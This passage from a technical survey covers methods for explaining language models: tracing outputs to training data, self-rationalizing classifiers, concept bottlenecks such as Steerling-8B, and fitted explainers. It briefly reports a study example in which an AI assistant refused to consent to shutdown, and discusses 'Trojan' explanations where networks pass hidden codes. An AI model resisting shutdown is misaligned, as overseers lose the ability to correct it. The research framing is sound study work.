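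Calculating the training gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would still take as much compute as pretraining itself. Grosse and colleagues therefore scanned only a fraction of the corpus, at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, and reused each gradient for dozens of test examples. They also considered only the feed-forward layers. The sequences they didn't scan may well include more influential ones.

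One test example was a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the training sequences ranked most influential included a news report about a government with "no right to continue existing", which shares words with the conversation but is otherwise unrelated. For the largest model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks the crew to stay. In eight test examples examined closely, adding one more copy of any single sequence to the training data would have multiplied the probability of the response by at most about 2.7, and few sequences would have come close to that. Naming one document as the source of such a response would therefore be misleading.

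Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched an entire corpus of 160 billion tokens, divided into 365 million passages, for training examples that influenced the outputs of a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient into 65,536 numbers, then stores and reuses them for every question. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also scales all gradients to the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank highest.

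In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model towards and away from a text it has generated, then measure how the loss on each training example changes. Measuring a loss takes only a forward pass, so the method avoids calculating a gradient for every training example.

### Influential passages and passages that state the fact

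Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the model. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. For 5,415 factual prompts, they scored each method by how high it ranked a passage stating the fact, with 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. BM25 averaged 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338.

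TrackStar did better on the other test. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model was too expensive, so Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on each of the ten highest-ranked passages. A step on one of TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 points, more than even sentences known to state the fact, which raised it by 0.52.

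Some influential passages help the model guess a fact without stating it. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the passage TrackStar ranked first was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia. If so, that passage explains the answer better than a biography of Shumye that the model barely learned from.

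The extra training step is a biased test, however, because its effect is roughly a product of two gradients, much like the calculation TrackStar uses to choose passages. The step also measures how a passage would change the finished model, rather than how it changed the model during pretraining. As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, the model may learn common facts early in training, after which passages stating them produce only small gradients.

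### Comparisons with retraining

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. Large networks usually have many equally good solutions, and training stops before reaching any of them. For these reasons, Grosse and colleagues instead estimated how the model would respond to an added example while staying close to its current weights and predictions. Their estimates correlated well with this response on a model with 810 million parameters, but they did not compare the estimates with retraining or establish how well this response reflects the course of real training.

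Results on retraining and related tests have been mixed. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, because a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data.

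In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested tracing methods by removing the sentences that carried a particular property from the training data. The property could be a grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself", or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one with the relevant sentences and one without. They kept a test item only if the full model got it right and the other got it wrong, which confirmed that the removed sentences had mattered.

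Ranking all the training data would have taken too much computation, so the researchers applied influence functions to a sample of about 5 million sentences. The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property. The ranking may still be correct, since sentences without the property can also teach it. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models learned to accept phrases like "a beautiful five days" from related constructions, after researchers had removed every such phrase from the training data.

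Retraining is also an imperfect standard. Two training runs on the same data can differ by chance, and leaving out one example may have a smaller effect than that. Removing one example at a time can also miss the influence of redundant examples. If 50 documents state a fact, removing any one changes little, though the model may depend on the 50 together. "Awful" and "dreadful" both scored zero for the same reason when the analyst deleted one word at a time.

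Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured the effect of redundancy. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that the model could learn them only from the fine-tuning documents. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the proportion of those documents that EK-FAC ranked among its top results fell from 0.70 to 0.45. For TRAK, another gradient method, it fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1.

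Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the choice of loss and to averaging over all of a document's tokens. The usual loss for a token has a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing. Averaging dilutes their contribution further. Replacing the loss with the negative logarithm of p/(1 − p) removes the factor 1 − p. When Yu and colleagues used this loss and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the proportion found by a simple gradient product rose from 0.01 to 1.00 in one set-up with 50 documents per fact.

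The new loss also improved results by a factor of up to 4.9 when models were retrained on a separate benchmark of real facts. This is stronger evidence for the new loss than the perfect score on invented facts, because BM25 also did well on those, helped by the functions' unusual names.

### Nearest neighbours and text search

Nearest-neighbour methods need no gradients. The analyst runs every training example through the trained model and stores the model's internal representation of each one. The analyst then does the same for the test input and retrieves the k training examples with the closest representations. For a classifier, the proportion of these neighbours with the predicted label shows how well the training data support the prediction. Sun and colleagues report that this method can also expose mislabelled examples.

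Similarity does not imply causal influence. The model learned its representations from the whole corpus, so two texts can end up close together even if neither affected how the model handles the other. In the one-word model above, a review whose label equals its word's weight has a gradient of zero, so removing it changes nothing, even though it could be identical to the test input and therefore its nearest neighbour. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, similarity between final-layer representations was a poor guide to the source documents in every setting.

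The connection is closer in *landmark* methods, a variant that Sun and colleagues also describe, because the model itself classifies a text by comparing it with selected training examples. Relevance propagation then identifies which comparisons influenced the result. For example, one such system classified "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" as asking for a location, and the explanation was the training example "What is the capital of California?". But developers have to build the comparison into the model from the start.

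Text search looks for the output's exact words in the corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. It then finds the longest matches for a response, keeps those made up of rarer words, and ranks the documents that contain them. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens took 4.46 seconds on average.

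In OLMoTrace, a user can click on a claim about when the Space Needle was built and read the web page that contains the same words. However, Liu and colleagues warn that matches are neither causes of the output nor evidence that it is true. Exact matching also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming identifiers in code broke up the matches, so OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for passages longer than 15 tokens.

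| System | Largest model | Text searched | How its developers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence functions | 52 billion parameters | at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens | against a modified training objective, on models of up to 810 million parameters |
| TrackStar | 8 billion parameters | 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens | one more training step on each top passage |
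| OLMoTrace | 32 billion parameters | 3.2 billion documents, 4.6 trillion tokens | ratings of topical relevance |

### From a salient word to its training examples

The hybrid method that Sun and colleagues describe combines gradients with influence functions to find the training examples that made a word salient. For word i, it calculates wᵢ, the gradient of the class score with respect to the word's vector. It then puts wᵢ in place of the test loss in the influence formula:

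I(z, wᵢ) = −(∇wᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇wᵢ describes how the word's gradient would change if the model's parameters changed. The result estimates how giving z more weight in training would change how sensitive the model is to the word. Repeating the calculation with a token removed from z shows which part of the training example was responsible for that effect.

One test review read "it's not life-affirming – its vulgar and mean, but i liked it", and the salient word was "liked". For BERT, the top training example was a review that called a film about the philosopher Derrida "all but useless" as an introduction to his ideas but "invaluable" as a portrait. That review doesn't contain "like", but it also turns from criticism to praise. One example is weak evidence that BERT had learned this pattern. The method can also fail at either step, because a gradient can miss an important word and an influence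 estimate can pick the wrong training example.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a model's internal components, rather than its outputs, to training data. It then changes the data to check whether the components develop differently.

### Comparison with test-based methods

Test-based methods explain an output by words in the input, so their explanations come from the same domain as the input. A training-based method accepts input from any domain but can return only documents from the corpus it searches. If a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews labels a clinical-trial report, influence functions applied to the fine-tuning data will return film reviews. That result may be correct and useful, since it shows that the classifier learned the task from unrelated text. But the method ranks some review first even when none had much effect. If the model learned its medical vocabulary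 in pretraining, the analyst will find the relevant documents only by searching the pretraining corpus.

Developers of large models often keep their training data private, so few outsiders can search it. An analyst with access still has to index the corpus or calculate gradients for it. EK-FAC and TrackStar also need training data to fit their approximations of the Hessian, whereas a gradient at the input needs only the model and the text. Developers can index the training data in advance. Those of Steerling-8B did so to let the system retrieve training text similar to an output, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes.

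Most training-based methods are also post-hoc, so timing does not separate the two groups. An exception is *turn-over dropout*, which trains a different part of the network on each example and later compares the part that learned from the example with the part that did not. This avoids computing the Hessian but has to be built into training.

Claims about training examples are also harder to check than claims about input words. Testing a word takes one more model call with the word deleted, but confirming that a training document mattered may require retraining the model without it.

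## Models trained to explain themselves

The words highlighted in a heat map may not be the ones that decided a prediction, because the model read all the other words too. Some developers avoid this problem by building the explanation into the model. In one design, an *extractor* chooses a rationale and a separate classifier receives only the words in it. In another, a language model's predictions pass through a layer of concepts with names such as "sports". Both designs show exactly what information reached the final stage of the model, but much less about why the earlier stages passed it on. They also explain only models built this way.

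### Selecting words before predicting

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the select-then-predict design for neural text classifiers. An extractor reads the whole text and calculates a probability of keeping each word. A random draw with that probability then sets zₜ to 1 to keep word t or to 0 to drop it. A classifier predicts the answer from the kept words alone.

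Nobody tells the extractor which words make a good rationale. The two networks learn together from ordinary labelled texts, by minimising the expected value of

cost(z) = ‖ŷ(z) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here ŷ(z) is the prediction from the kept words and y is the correct answer, so the first term measures the error. The λ₁ term is a *sparsity* penalty, which grows with each word kept. Without it, the extractor could keep the entire text and explain nothing. The λ₂ term grows with each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours whole phrases. In "the plot was not good", keeping "not good" adds a penalty of 2λ₁ + λ₂, while keeping "plot" and "good" adds 2λ₁ + 3λ₂.

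Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews, in which drinkers rate a beer's appearance, smell and other qualities separately. In 994 of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences concerned each quality. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, its extractor kept 14 per cent of the words, and 96.3 per cent of those came from sentences about appearance. When a similar number of words was chosen by attention weight, the figure was 80.6 per cent. These figures compare rationales with human markings, so they measure plausibility. The claim that the rationales are faithful rests on the design, because the classifier receives only the words that the extractor keeps.

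### Gradients through a discrete choice

Training needs a gradient, but keeping or dropping a word is a jump with nothing in between. Averaging the cost over every possible selection would avoid the problem, but a text of L words has 2^L selections. Lei and colleagues instead drew a few selections at random and used the identity

gradient of the expected cost = E[ cost(z) × ∂ log p(z)/∂θ ]

where p(z) is the probability of the selection and θ stands for the extractor's weights. This technique, called REINFORCE, gives the right answer on average, but single estimates vary widely. Suppose the extractor keeps a word with probability 0.5, and the cost is 0.4 with the word and 1.0 without it. Raising the probability changes the expected cost at a rate of −0.6. A draw that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.4/0.5 = +0.8, and a draw that drops it gives −1.0/0.5 = −2.0. The average is −0.6, but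 half of the draws point in the wrong direction.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the on-off choice with a number h between 0 and 1 that often lands exactly on 0 or 1. They call its distribution *HardKuma*. The extractor outputs two numbers, a and b, for each word, and the software draws u at random between 0 and 1 and computes

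k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l)k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The limits l and r lie slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, for instance −0.1 and 1.1. Every t below 0 becomes exactly 0, and every t above 1 becomes 1. With those limits and a = b = 0.5, the extractor drops the word completely about 16 per cent of the time and keeps it completely about 21 per cent of the time. All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on the extractor, so ordinary gradients can pass through h to a and b.

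The probability that h is 0 also has an exact formula, so the expected number of kept words, Σ(1 − P(hₜ = 0)), is a smooth function. Training can then adjust the penalty automatically until the extractor keeps a chosen share of the text. On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached 98.1 per cent for appearance and 89.8 per cent for palate. When Bastings and colleagues reimplemented the older method with the same amount of text, it reached 94.8 and 80.5 per cent.

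A word with an h of 0.3 reaches the classifier at reduced strength. A display that only highlights words with h above 0 does not show that reduction.

### Training in stages

Joint training remained difficult. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that both earlier methods tended to keep either all of the text or none of it. Their alternative, FRESH, separates the training into three steps:

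1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score the words of each text with a post-hoc method, such as attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the passage with the highest total score. A second network can learn to imitate these choices, but a fixed rule works about as well.
3. Train a new classifier that sees only the kept words.

The table gives the best macro-averaged F1 score for each design, where 1 is perfect. All the models use BERT or a closely related model, and the HardKuma column is for a variant of the original HardKuma.

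| Text | Share kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | no result | 0.94 |
| Passages with questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

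FRESH was also more stable than the older REINFORCE design. On film-review sentences, five runs of FRESH's best version scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while REINFORCE runs ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. But producing explanations lowered the score on these sentences from 0.90 to 0.81, which nearly doubled the shortfall from a perfect score.

The post-hoc scores in the first step don't need to be faithful, because the classifier they describe doesn't make the final predictions. Poor scores produce poor rationales and lower accuracy, but each rationale still contains all the text that the new classifier saw. Jain and colleagues call this "faithful by construction".

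The guarantee does not cover how FRESH chooses the words. Suppose FRESH ranks the words in "not good" by the size of their gradients in the two-word classifier and keeps only the top one. It keeps "not", whose gradient is −3.5, and the new classifier predicts "negative" from "not" alone. Without "good" in the text, the gradient for "not" would be only −0.5. The word "good" therefore affected the choice, although the new classifier never saw it and the explanation omits it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot readily show why it selected a rationale or how the classifier uses the words in it.

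People could often predict the label from the rationales, but this was a weak test because they could often predict it from random passages too. They were right 92 per cent of the time with a continuous passage that FRESH chose from a film review, and 84 per cent with a random passage of the same length. On the passages with questions, the figures were 69 and 65 per cent.

FRESH resembles a joint method because it uses the explanation to make predictions, but it is not strictly one because its parts are trained separately. Its extractor also learned or inherited its choices from one corpus. Later researchers tested FRESH and HardKuma on text from other domains.

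### Private codes

An extractor and a classifier that are trained together can develop a code. Suppose the extractor detects a review's sentiment from the whole text, then passes on only a comma if the review is negative or a full stop if it is positive. The classifier learns what each mark stands for, and the system is accurate. The mark is a faithful rationale because the classifier saw nothing else, but it is useless to a person.

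Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a *Trojan explanation*. The code could also be the position or number of the selected words. A third possibility is a default class, which the classifier predicts whenever the rationale contains no evidence for any other class.

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such codes by training another network to predict each system's decisions from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without the words. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

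| Text | Chance | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News articles | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Full film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | no result | 54.2 |

The patterns therefore carry information about the answer, but this does not prove that the classifiers used it. An extractor that had not learned to signal the answer could produce the same result if, for example, angry reviewers tend to save their complaints for the end. The lower figures for FRESH fit its design, since its extractor gets no feedback from the final classifier and so training does not push the two toward a shared code. But FRESH relies on scores from a classifier that has already processed the full text, and those scores can still carry that classifier's decision.

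An extractor can also mislead with words that look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the extractor has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and developers have also trained it to select the words that people would highlight. People rarely give "Iran" as a reason, so the extractor classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but outputs "disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, but a user who sees only "disappointed" would have no reason to suspect this.

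Several fixes try to restrict what the extractor can do. A design from 2019 adds a third, adversarial network and requires the rationale to contain all the relevant information. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a common set-up in which a penalty keeps the share of the input selected close to a preset level. The extractor selects using Gumbel-softmax, another way to get gradients from a discrete selection. It still learns by cooperating with the classifier, so if only length is limited, it could still pass the classifier a short code.

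In Jacovi and Goldberg's *predict-select-verify* design, the classifier instead makes its prediction first, using the full text. The extractor then selects words that support the prediction, and the system checks that the classifier gives the same answer from those words alone. Because the prediction comes first, selection cannot influence it or reduce its accuracy.

As a result, we can no longer claim that the prediction used only the rationale. We can say only that the rationale would have been enough for the prediction, as in post-hoc sufficiency tests. The single word "did", which was enough for DrQA to repeat its answer about Tesla, would pass the same check. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this risk by including randomly shortened texts in fine-tuning. Because many different selections can pass, they also look for words that favour the predicted class over a particular alternative.

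### Concept bottlenecks

The extractor and the classifier can develop a code because the words passed between them can take on any meaning. A *concept bottleneck* fixes the meanings in advance. One part of the model scores the input for a list of concepts that people have named, and the final part makes its prediction from those scores. Developers train the model to get both the concepts and the answers right, so they need training texts labelled with both. When the final part is linear, each concept's contribution is its score multiplied by a weight.

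Concepts can represent combinations that word scores cannot. In the two-word classifier, S = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn. Suppose a bottleneck has concepts for "praise" (g), "negation" (n) and "negated praise" (gn). For "not good", their contributions are +2, −0.5 and −3, which add up to −1.5. The −3 has its own concept, so it doesn't have to be divided between the two words.

This works only if someone thought to include "negated praise" as a concept. Without it, a linear final stage cannot compute the negation, and the classifier loses accuracy. Gao and colleagues describe *hybrid* bottlenecks, which avoid this loss by adding a side channel that lets information reach the final stage without passing through a named concept. The −3 could pass through that channel unlabeled.

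It could also be hidden under the wrong name. Suppose the score for "negation" rises from 1 to 7 whenever "good" is present. The score's contribution becomes −0.5 × 7 = −3.5, and the total is again −1.5. The arithmetic is exact and the prediction is right, but the score for "negation" now also records whether the text contains "good". This is called *concept leakage*. CB-LLM, a hybrid bottleneck for language models, addresses the reverse problem, in which concept information gets into the side channel, by using adversarial training to remove it.

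Other designs do not use labelled concepts. Codebook Features builds a model's internal states from a limited set of learned vectors, and people then try to work out what each vector means. Gao and colleagues note that the original paper reports results only for relatively small language models and a limited set of tasks.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, applies the hybrid design to a general language model with 8 billion parameters. A transformer turns the text into a vector h at each position, and the *concept module* splits h into three parts:

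h = k̂ + û + ε

The vector k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts. The vector û does the same for a much larger number of concepts without names, which the model finds for itself. The residual ε is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so the logit for any output token y, with weights W_y, also splits exactly:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Exactness alone guarantees little, because ε is defined as the remainder. The sum would be just as exact if the named concepts were random directions and the residual did all the work. In the paper on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual would make the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". The quality of the explanation therefore depends on training, which combines four objectives:

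- predict masked words, as in an ordinary model of this type
- predict which named concepts are present
- make the unnamed concepts represent what the named ones leave out
- keep the named and unnamed parts from duplicating each other

Training also drops part of the residual at random, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

Each concept label applies to a whole passage, not a single word. If the model gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at the three masked positions in a passage, the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93, and training compares that figure with the label. Early in training, the software often replaces the model's concept predictions with the labels, which stops the model from using unreliable predictions to carry other information.

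Masks also provide a baseline for scoring input words. Steerling-8B was trained to generate text by filling in masked positions, so it can treat a mask as missing information. It scores input words with integrated gradients, starting from the mask's vector. This is a better starting point than zeros because training included masks but not zero vectors. Madsen and colleagues claim that the model was trained on every state along the path from mask to word, but that seems too strong because training did not include the vectors between the two.

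Guide Labs pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens and trained it further on 150 billion tokens with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison cannot show how much the concepts alone lower the score, because the models also differ in their data and in how they generate text.

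The scaling experiments are more informative. Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute, using both next-word and masked-word prediction. Adding concepts carried a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. With more compute, the models predicted concepts more accurately, relied less on the residual and separated the named concepts more cleanly from the unnamed ones. Trends fitted to the small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11 nats, the usual unit of loss. The concept module makes up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Guide Labs projects less than 1 per cent for the largest models.

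All of these figures come from the developer. One measure, how well concepts match their names, also depends on another language model's judgement.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues present Steerling-8B as an answer to a general weakness of post-hoc methods. They break faithfulness down into two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how the output changes when someone intervenes, for example by masking a word, to within a stated tolerance.
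- **Validity:** training prepared the model for the altered states that the intervention creates.

They argue that ordinary training guarantees neither agreement nor validity. Gradients can violate agreement because they describe tiny changes, while users want to know what happens when a whole word is removed. Deletion and SHAP can violate validity because they create inputs unlike the training data. A classifier that detects a concept in a model's hidden states can violate agreement because the model may not use what the classifier finds. So can a written chain of thought, because training never tied the text to the computation. In their view, better algorithms cannot solve the problem, since nobody built the model to support such explanations.

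The conditions are useful because analysts can test them, and the two-word classifier shows how hard agreement is to achieve. Integrated gradients give "good" a positive score, which wrongly predicts that removing it from "not good" would lower S. Leave-one-out correctly predicts the effect of this removal, but its scores of −1.0 and −3.5 imply that removing both words would raise S to +3.0, when the true value is 0. One score per word cannot predict every removal, because each word's effect depends on the other word.

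Steerling-8B's input scores have the same problem. Madsen and colleagues define a word's contribution as the change in the output when a mask replaces it, but they calculate the scores with integrated gradients, which can give a different number. Training with masks makes the replacement valid, but it doesn't make the words' effects independent. When concept scores are changed in the final stage, the calculated effect matches the actual change in output exactly because that stage is linear. But Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's direction in many earlier layers, where the effects can interact.

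The argument also does not rule out post-hoc methods. Integrated gradients is itself post-hoc, and Steerling-8B uses it after training is finished. The classifiers fine-tuned with masks, described earlier, meet the validity condition for the same reason and need no concepts. The condition is therefore a requirement on how developers train the model, and post-hoc methods can benefit when the model meets it.

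Madsen and colleagues also object that two models with the same accuracy can produce contradictory explanations for the same input. This is a problem for anyone using an explanation to learn about the world, but it is not evidence that either explanation is unfaithful, because the two models may work differently. Steerling-8B's training procedure fixes the list of concepts across training runs, which makes explanations easier to compare, but each run can still use the concepts differently.

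### Models already in use

Like fine-tuning with masks, built-in explanations require a new model, so they cannot explain one already in use. Training a FRESH model on a hospital's notes would not show why the hospital's current classifier flagged a patient. Some designs reduce the work of building a new model. B-cos language models, for example, adapt a pretrained model by changing its layers and fine-tuning it, so that its calculations align better with the evidence in the input.

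A fixed list of concepts also reflects the corpus it came from. Guide Labs had a language model label passages from a sample of 6.6 million documents with short tags. Software grouped about 14 million distinct tags into clusters, which the language model then named. A smaller network labelled the full corpus. Science accounts for 38 per cent of the resulting concepts and medicine for 8 per cent, proportions that mirror the training data. Steerling-8B will still return concept scores for text about a subject that the sample hardly covered, but the list may have no name for the relevant idea. The idea's effect could then end up in the unnamed part, in the residual or under the nearest name.

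The names seem reasonable, but the evidence is limited. In a study of 100 concepts, people saw only the words most strongly associated with each one. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of their responses and incoherent or noisy words in 17 per cent. In a follow-up with 34 concepts, they rated how well the machine-written names fitted these words at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. These ratings test whether a name suits the words in the labelled passages, not whether the model's internal direction encodes that idea and nothing else.

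The main reason for doubt is leakage, in which a named concept also carries other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept that encodes "sports" together with hidden information about gender. Its contribution to the output would be numerically correct, but a user would attribute an effect of gender to sports. The training objective that separates named from unnamed concepts penalises only linear relationships between them, and it does not stop a named concept from carrying something extra. Users can see how much of a prediction the residual accounts for, because it is shown beside the concept scores, but they cannot tell leaked information apart from the rest of a named concept's score.

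## Explainers fitted to a finished model

An analyst who cannot replace a model can train a second network to explain it. Some of these learned explainers produce attribution scores much faster than the methods described earlier, and others identify what a layer represents, which word scores cannot do. But like the masking model fitted on film reviews, any of them may give wrong explanations on text unlike the corpus used to fit it.

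### Shapley values in a single pass

Shapley value estimates for text are often too noisy to use. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP five times on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, changing only the random seed. With 200 altered copies per review, word rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.16 and shared about one of their top five words. With 8,000 copies, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took 123 seconds on a data-centre GPU. A different estimator, which adds words in 25 random orders, reached a correlation of 0.84 and took 184 seconds.

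Yang and colleagues run the slow estimator once on a set of training texts, then train a BERT-based explainer to predict its scores. The explainer computes a vector for each token, and a linear layer turns each vector into a score. It needs as few as 5,000 training texts. It scores a new text in less than 50 milliseconds, without making altered copies of it.

Preparing 5,000 reviews at 184 seconds each takes 255 hours of GPU time. The explainer saves time after about 5,000 new reviews compared with running the slow estimator on every review, and after about 270,000 compared with Kernel SHAP at 200 copies, which takes 3.47 seconds per review. Each new classifier also needs its own training set.

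Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid computing Shapley values in advance. Their explainer φ takes an input x and outputs a score for each feature. Training minimises the average of

( v(T) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈T} φᵢ(x) )²

over many inputs x and random sets of features T. As before, v(T) is the model's output when only the features in T are present. The formula penalises the explainer when the scores of the features in T do not add up to the change those features cause. If the sets follow Kernel SHAP's weights and the scores satisfy completeness, a sufficiently flexible explainer with enough data learns the exact Shapley values. To enforce completeness, FastSHAP divides any difference between the scores' total and the correct total equally among the features.

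By default, v comes from another fitted network, a *surrogate* that learns to imitate the model when some features are hidden. This avoids feeding the original model strange inputs, but it makes the explanation depend on two networks fitted to the same data. Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on images and tables. On three tables with 12 to 96 features, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model calls to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Texts often contain far more tokens than that, so the result may not apply to them.

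The guarantee of exact values covers only inputs from the training distribution. Suppose an explainer for the two-word classifier learned from texts in which "good" and "not" never appeared together. For "plot not good", it repeats the scores it learned for the separate words: 0 for "plot", −0.5 for "not" and +2 for "good". These add up to 1.5, but S is −1.5. FastSHAP's correction subtracts 1 from each score, which gives −1, −1.5 and +1. The total is now right, and the scores are closer overall to the true values of 0, −2.0 and +0.5. But "plot" appears to count against the film, although the classifier ignores it. Kernel SHAP would get all three scores right from the eight possible copies of the text, because it queries the classifier itself.

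A fitted explainer also gives no sign when its scores are wrong, because it returns the same scores on every run. When Kernel SHAP uses too few copies, a second run reveals the problem by producing different scores. Before relying on the explainer for a new corpus, an analyst should run a slow estimator on a sample of the new texts and compare both the scores and the word rankings. Yang and colleagues found that two sets of scores can have a low mean squared error and still rank the words very differently. They also combined their explainer with sampling on individual texts, which improves the scores when more computation is available.

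### Learned weights for attention heads

*Attribution with Attention* (AT2), which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed for generated text, fits far fewer numbers. It scores *sources*, such as the sentences of a document that the model consulted, by how much they influenced the response. The score of source s is

Σ_h θ_h × a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the attention that head h paid to the source while the model wrote the response, and θ_h is a fitted coefficient for that head. To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random sets of sources from training examples and recorded how the probability of the original response changed. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted those changes.

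The coefficients matter because some heads are much more informative than others. Suppose head A copies facts and has a coefficient of 4, while head B mostly follows punctuation and has a coefficient of 0.1. One sentence receives 0.6 of A's attention and 0.1 of B's, so it scores 2.41. Another receives 0.1 and 0.8, so it scores 0.48. A plain average of the attention weights would rank the second sentence higher, at 0.45 against 0.35.

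When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a match report, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the report, while two other heads attended to unrelated words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 was about as reliable as methods that remove text for every new response, and several times more efficient. Using AT2's scores to discard unimportant context also improved answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark.

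AT2 needs only 1,024 coefficients for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, whereas an explainer the size of BERT has more than 100 million parameters. AT2 may transfer better because it has less room to memorise its training text and uses new attention weights from the model for each response. Its coefficients can still be wrong for a new domain. For example, a head that copies numbers from match reports may do little when the model summarises a contract, yet its coefficient stays the same. An analyst can test this by removing random sources from a few of the new documents and checking whether AT2's scores predict the effects.

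### Probes and verbal descriptions

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a property of the text, such as its sentiment, from a model's internal activations. The simplest kind computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and w and b are fitted parameters. To fit them, an analyst runs labelled texts through the model, stores the activations and trains the classifier to predict the labels. Applying the probe to a new text takes one dot product after the model's ordinary forward pass.

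A probe can fail on a new domain even though the model still represents the property. Suppose one activation is 1 when a text contains praise and another is 1 when it mentions an award; each is 0 otherwise. In the film reviews used to fit the probe, every positive review has both and every negative review has neither. A probe that computes praise + award − 1 gives +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. Hotel reviews rarely mention awards, so a positive one usually scores 0 and the probe cannot classify it, even though the model's activation for praise is still 1.

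Even on one corpus, a probe's weights are partly arbitrary. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, fitted a linear probe with 32,768 inputs and a penalty that set all but about 1,400 of its weights to zero. Which weights became zero depended on the random seed, so they fixed the seed. A list of the features such a probe uses therefore depends on the seed as well as on the model.

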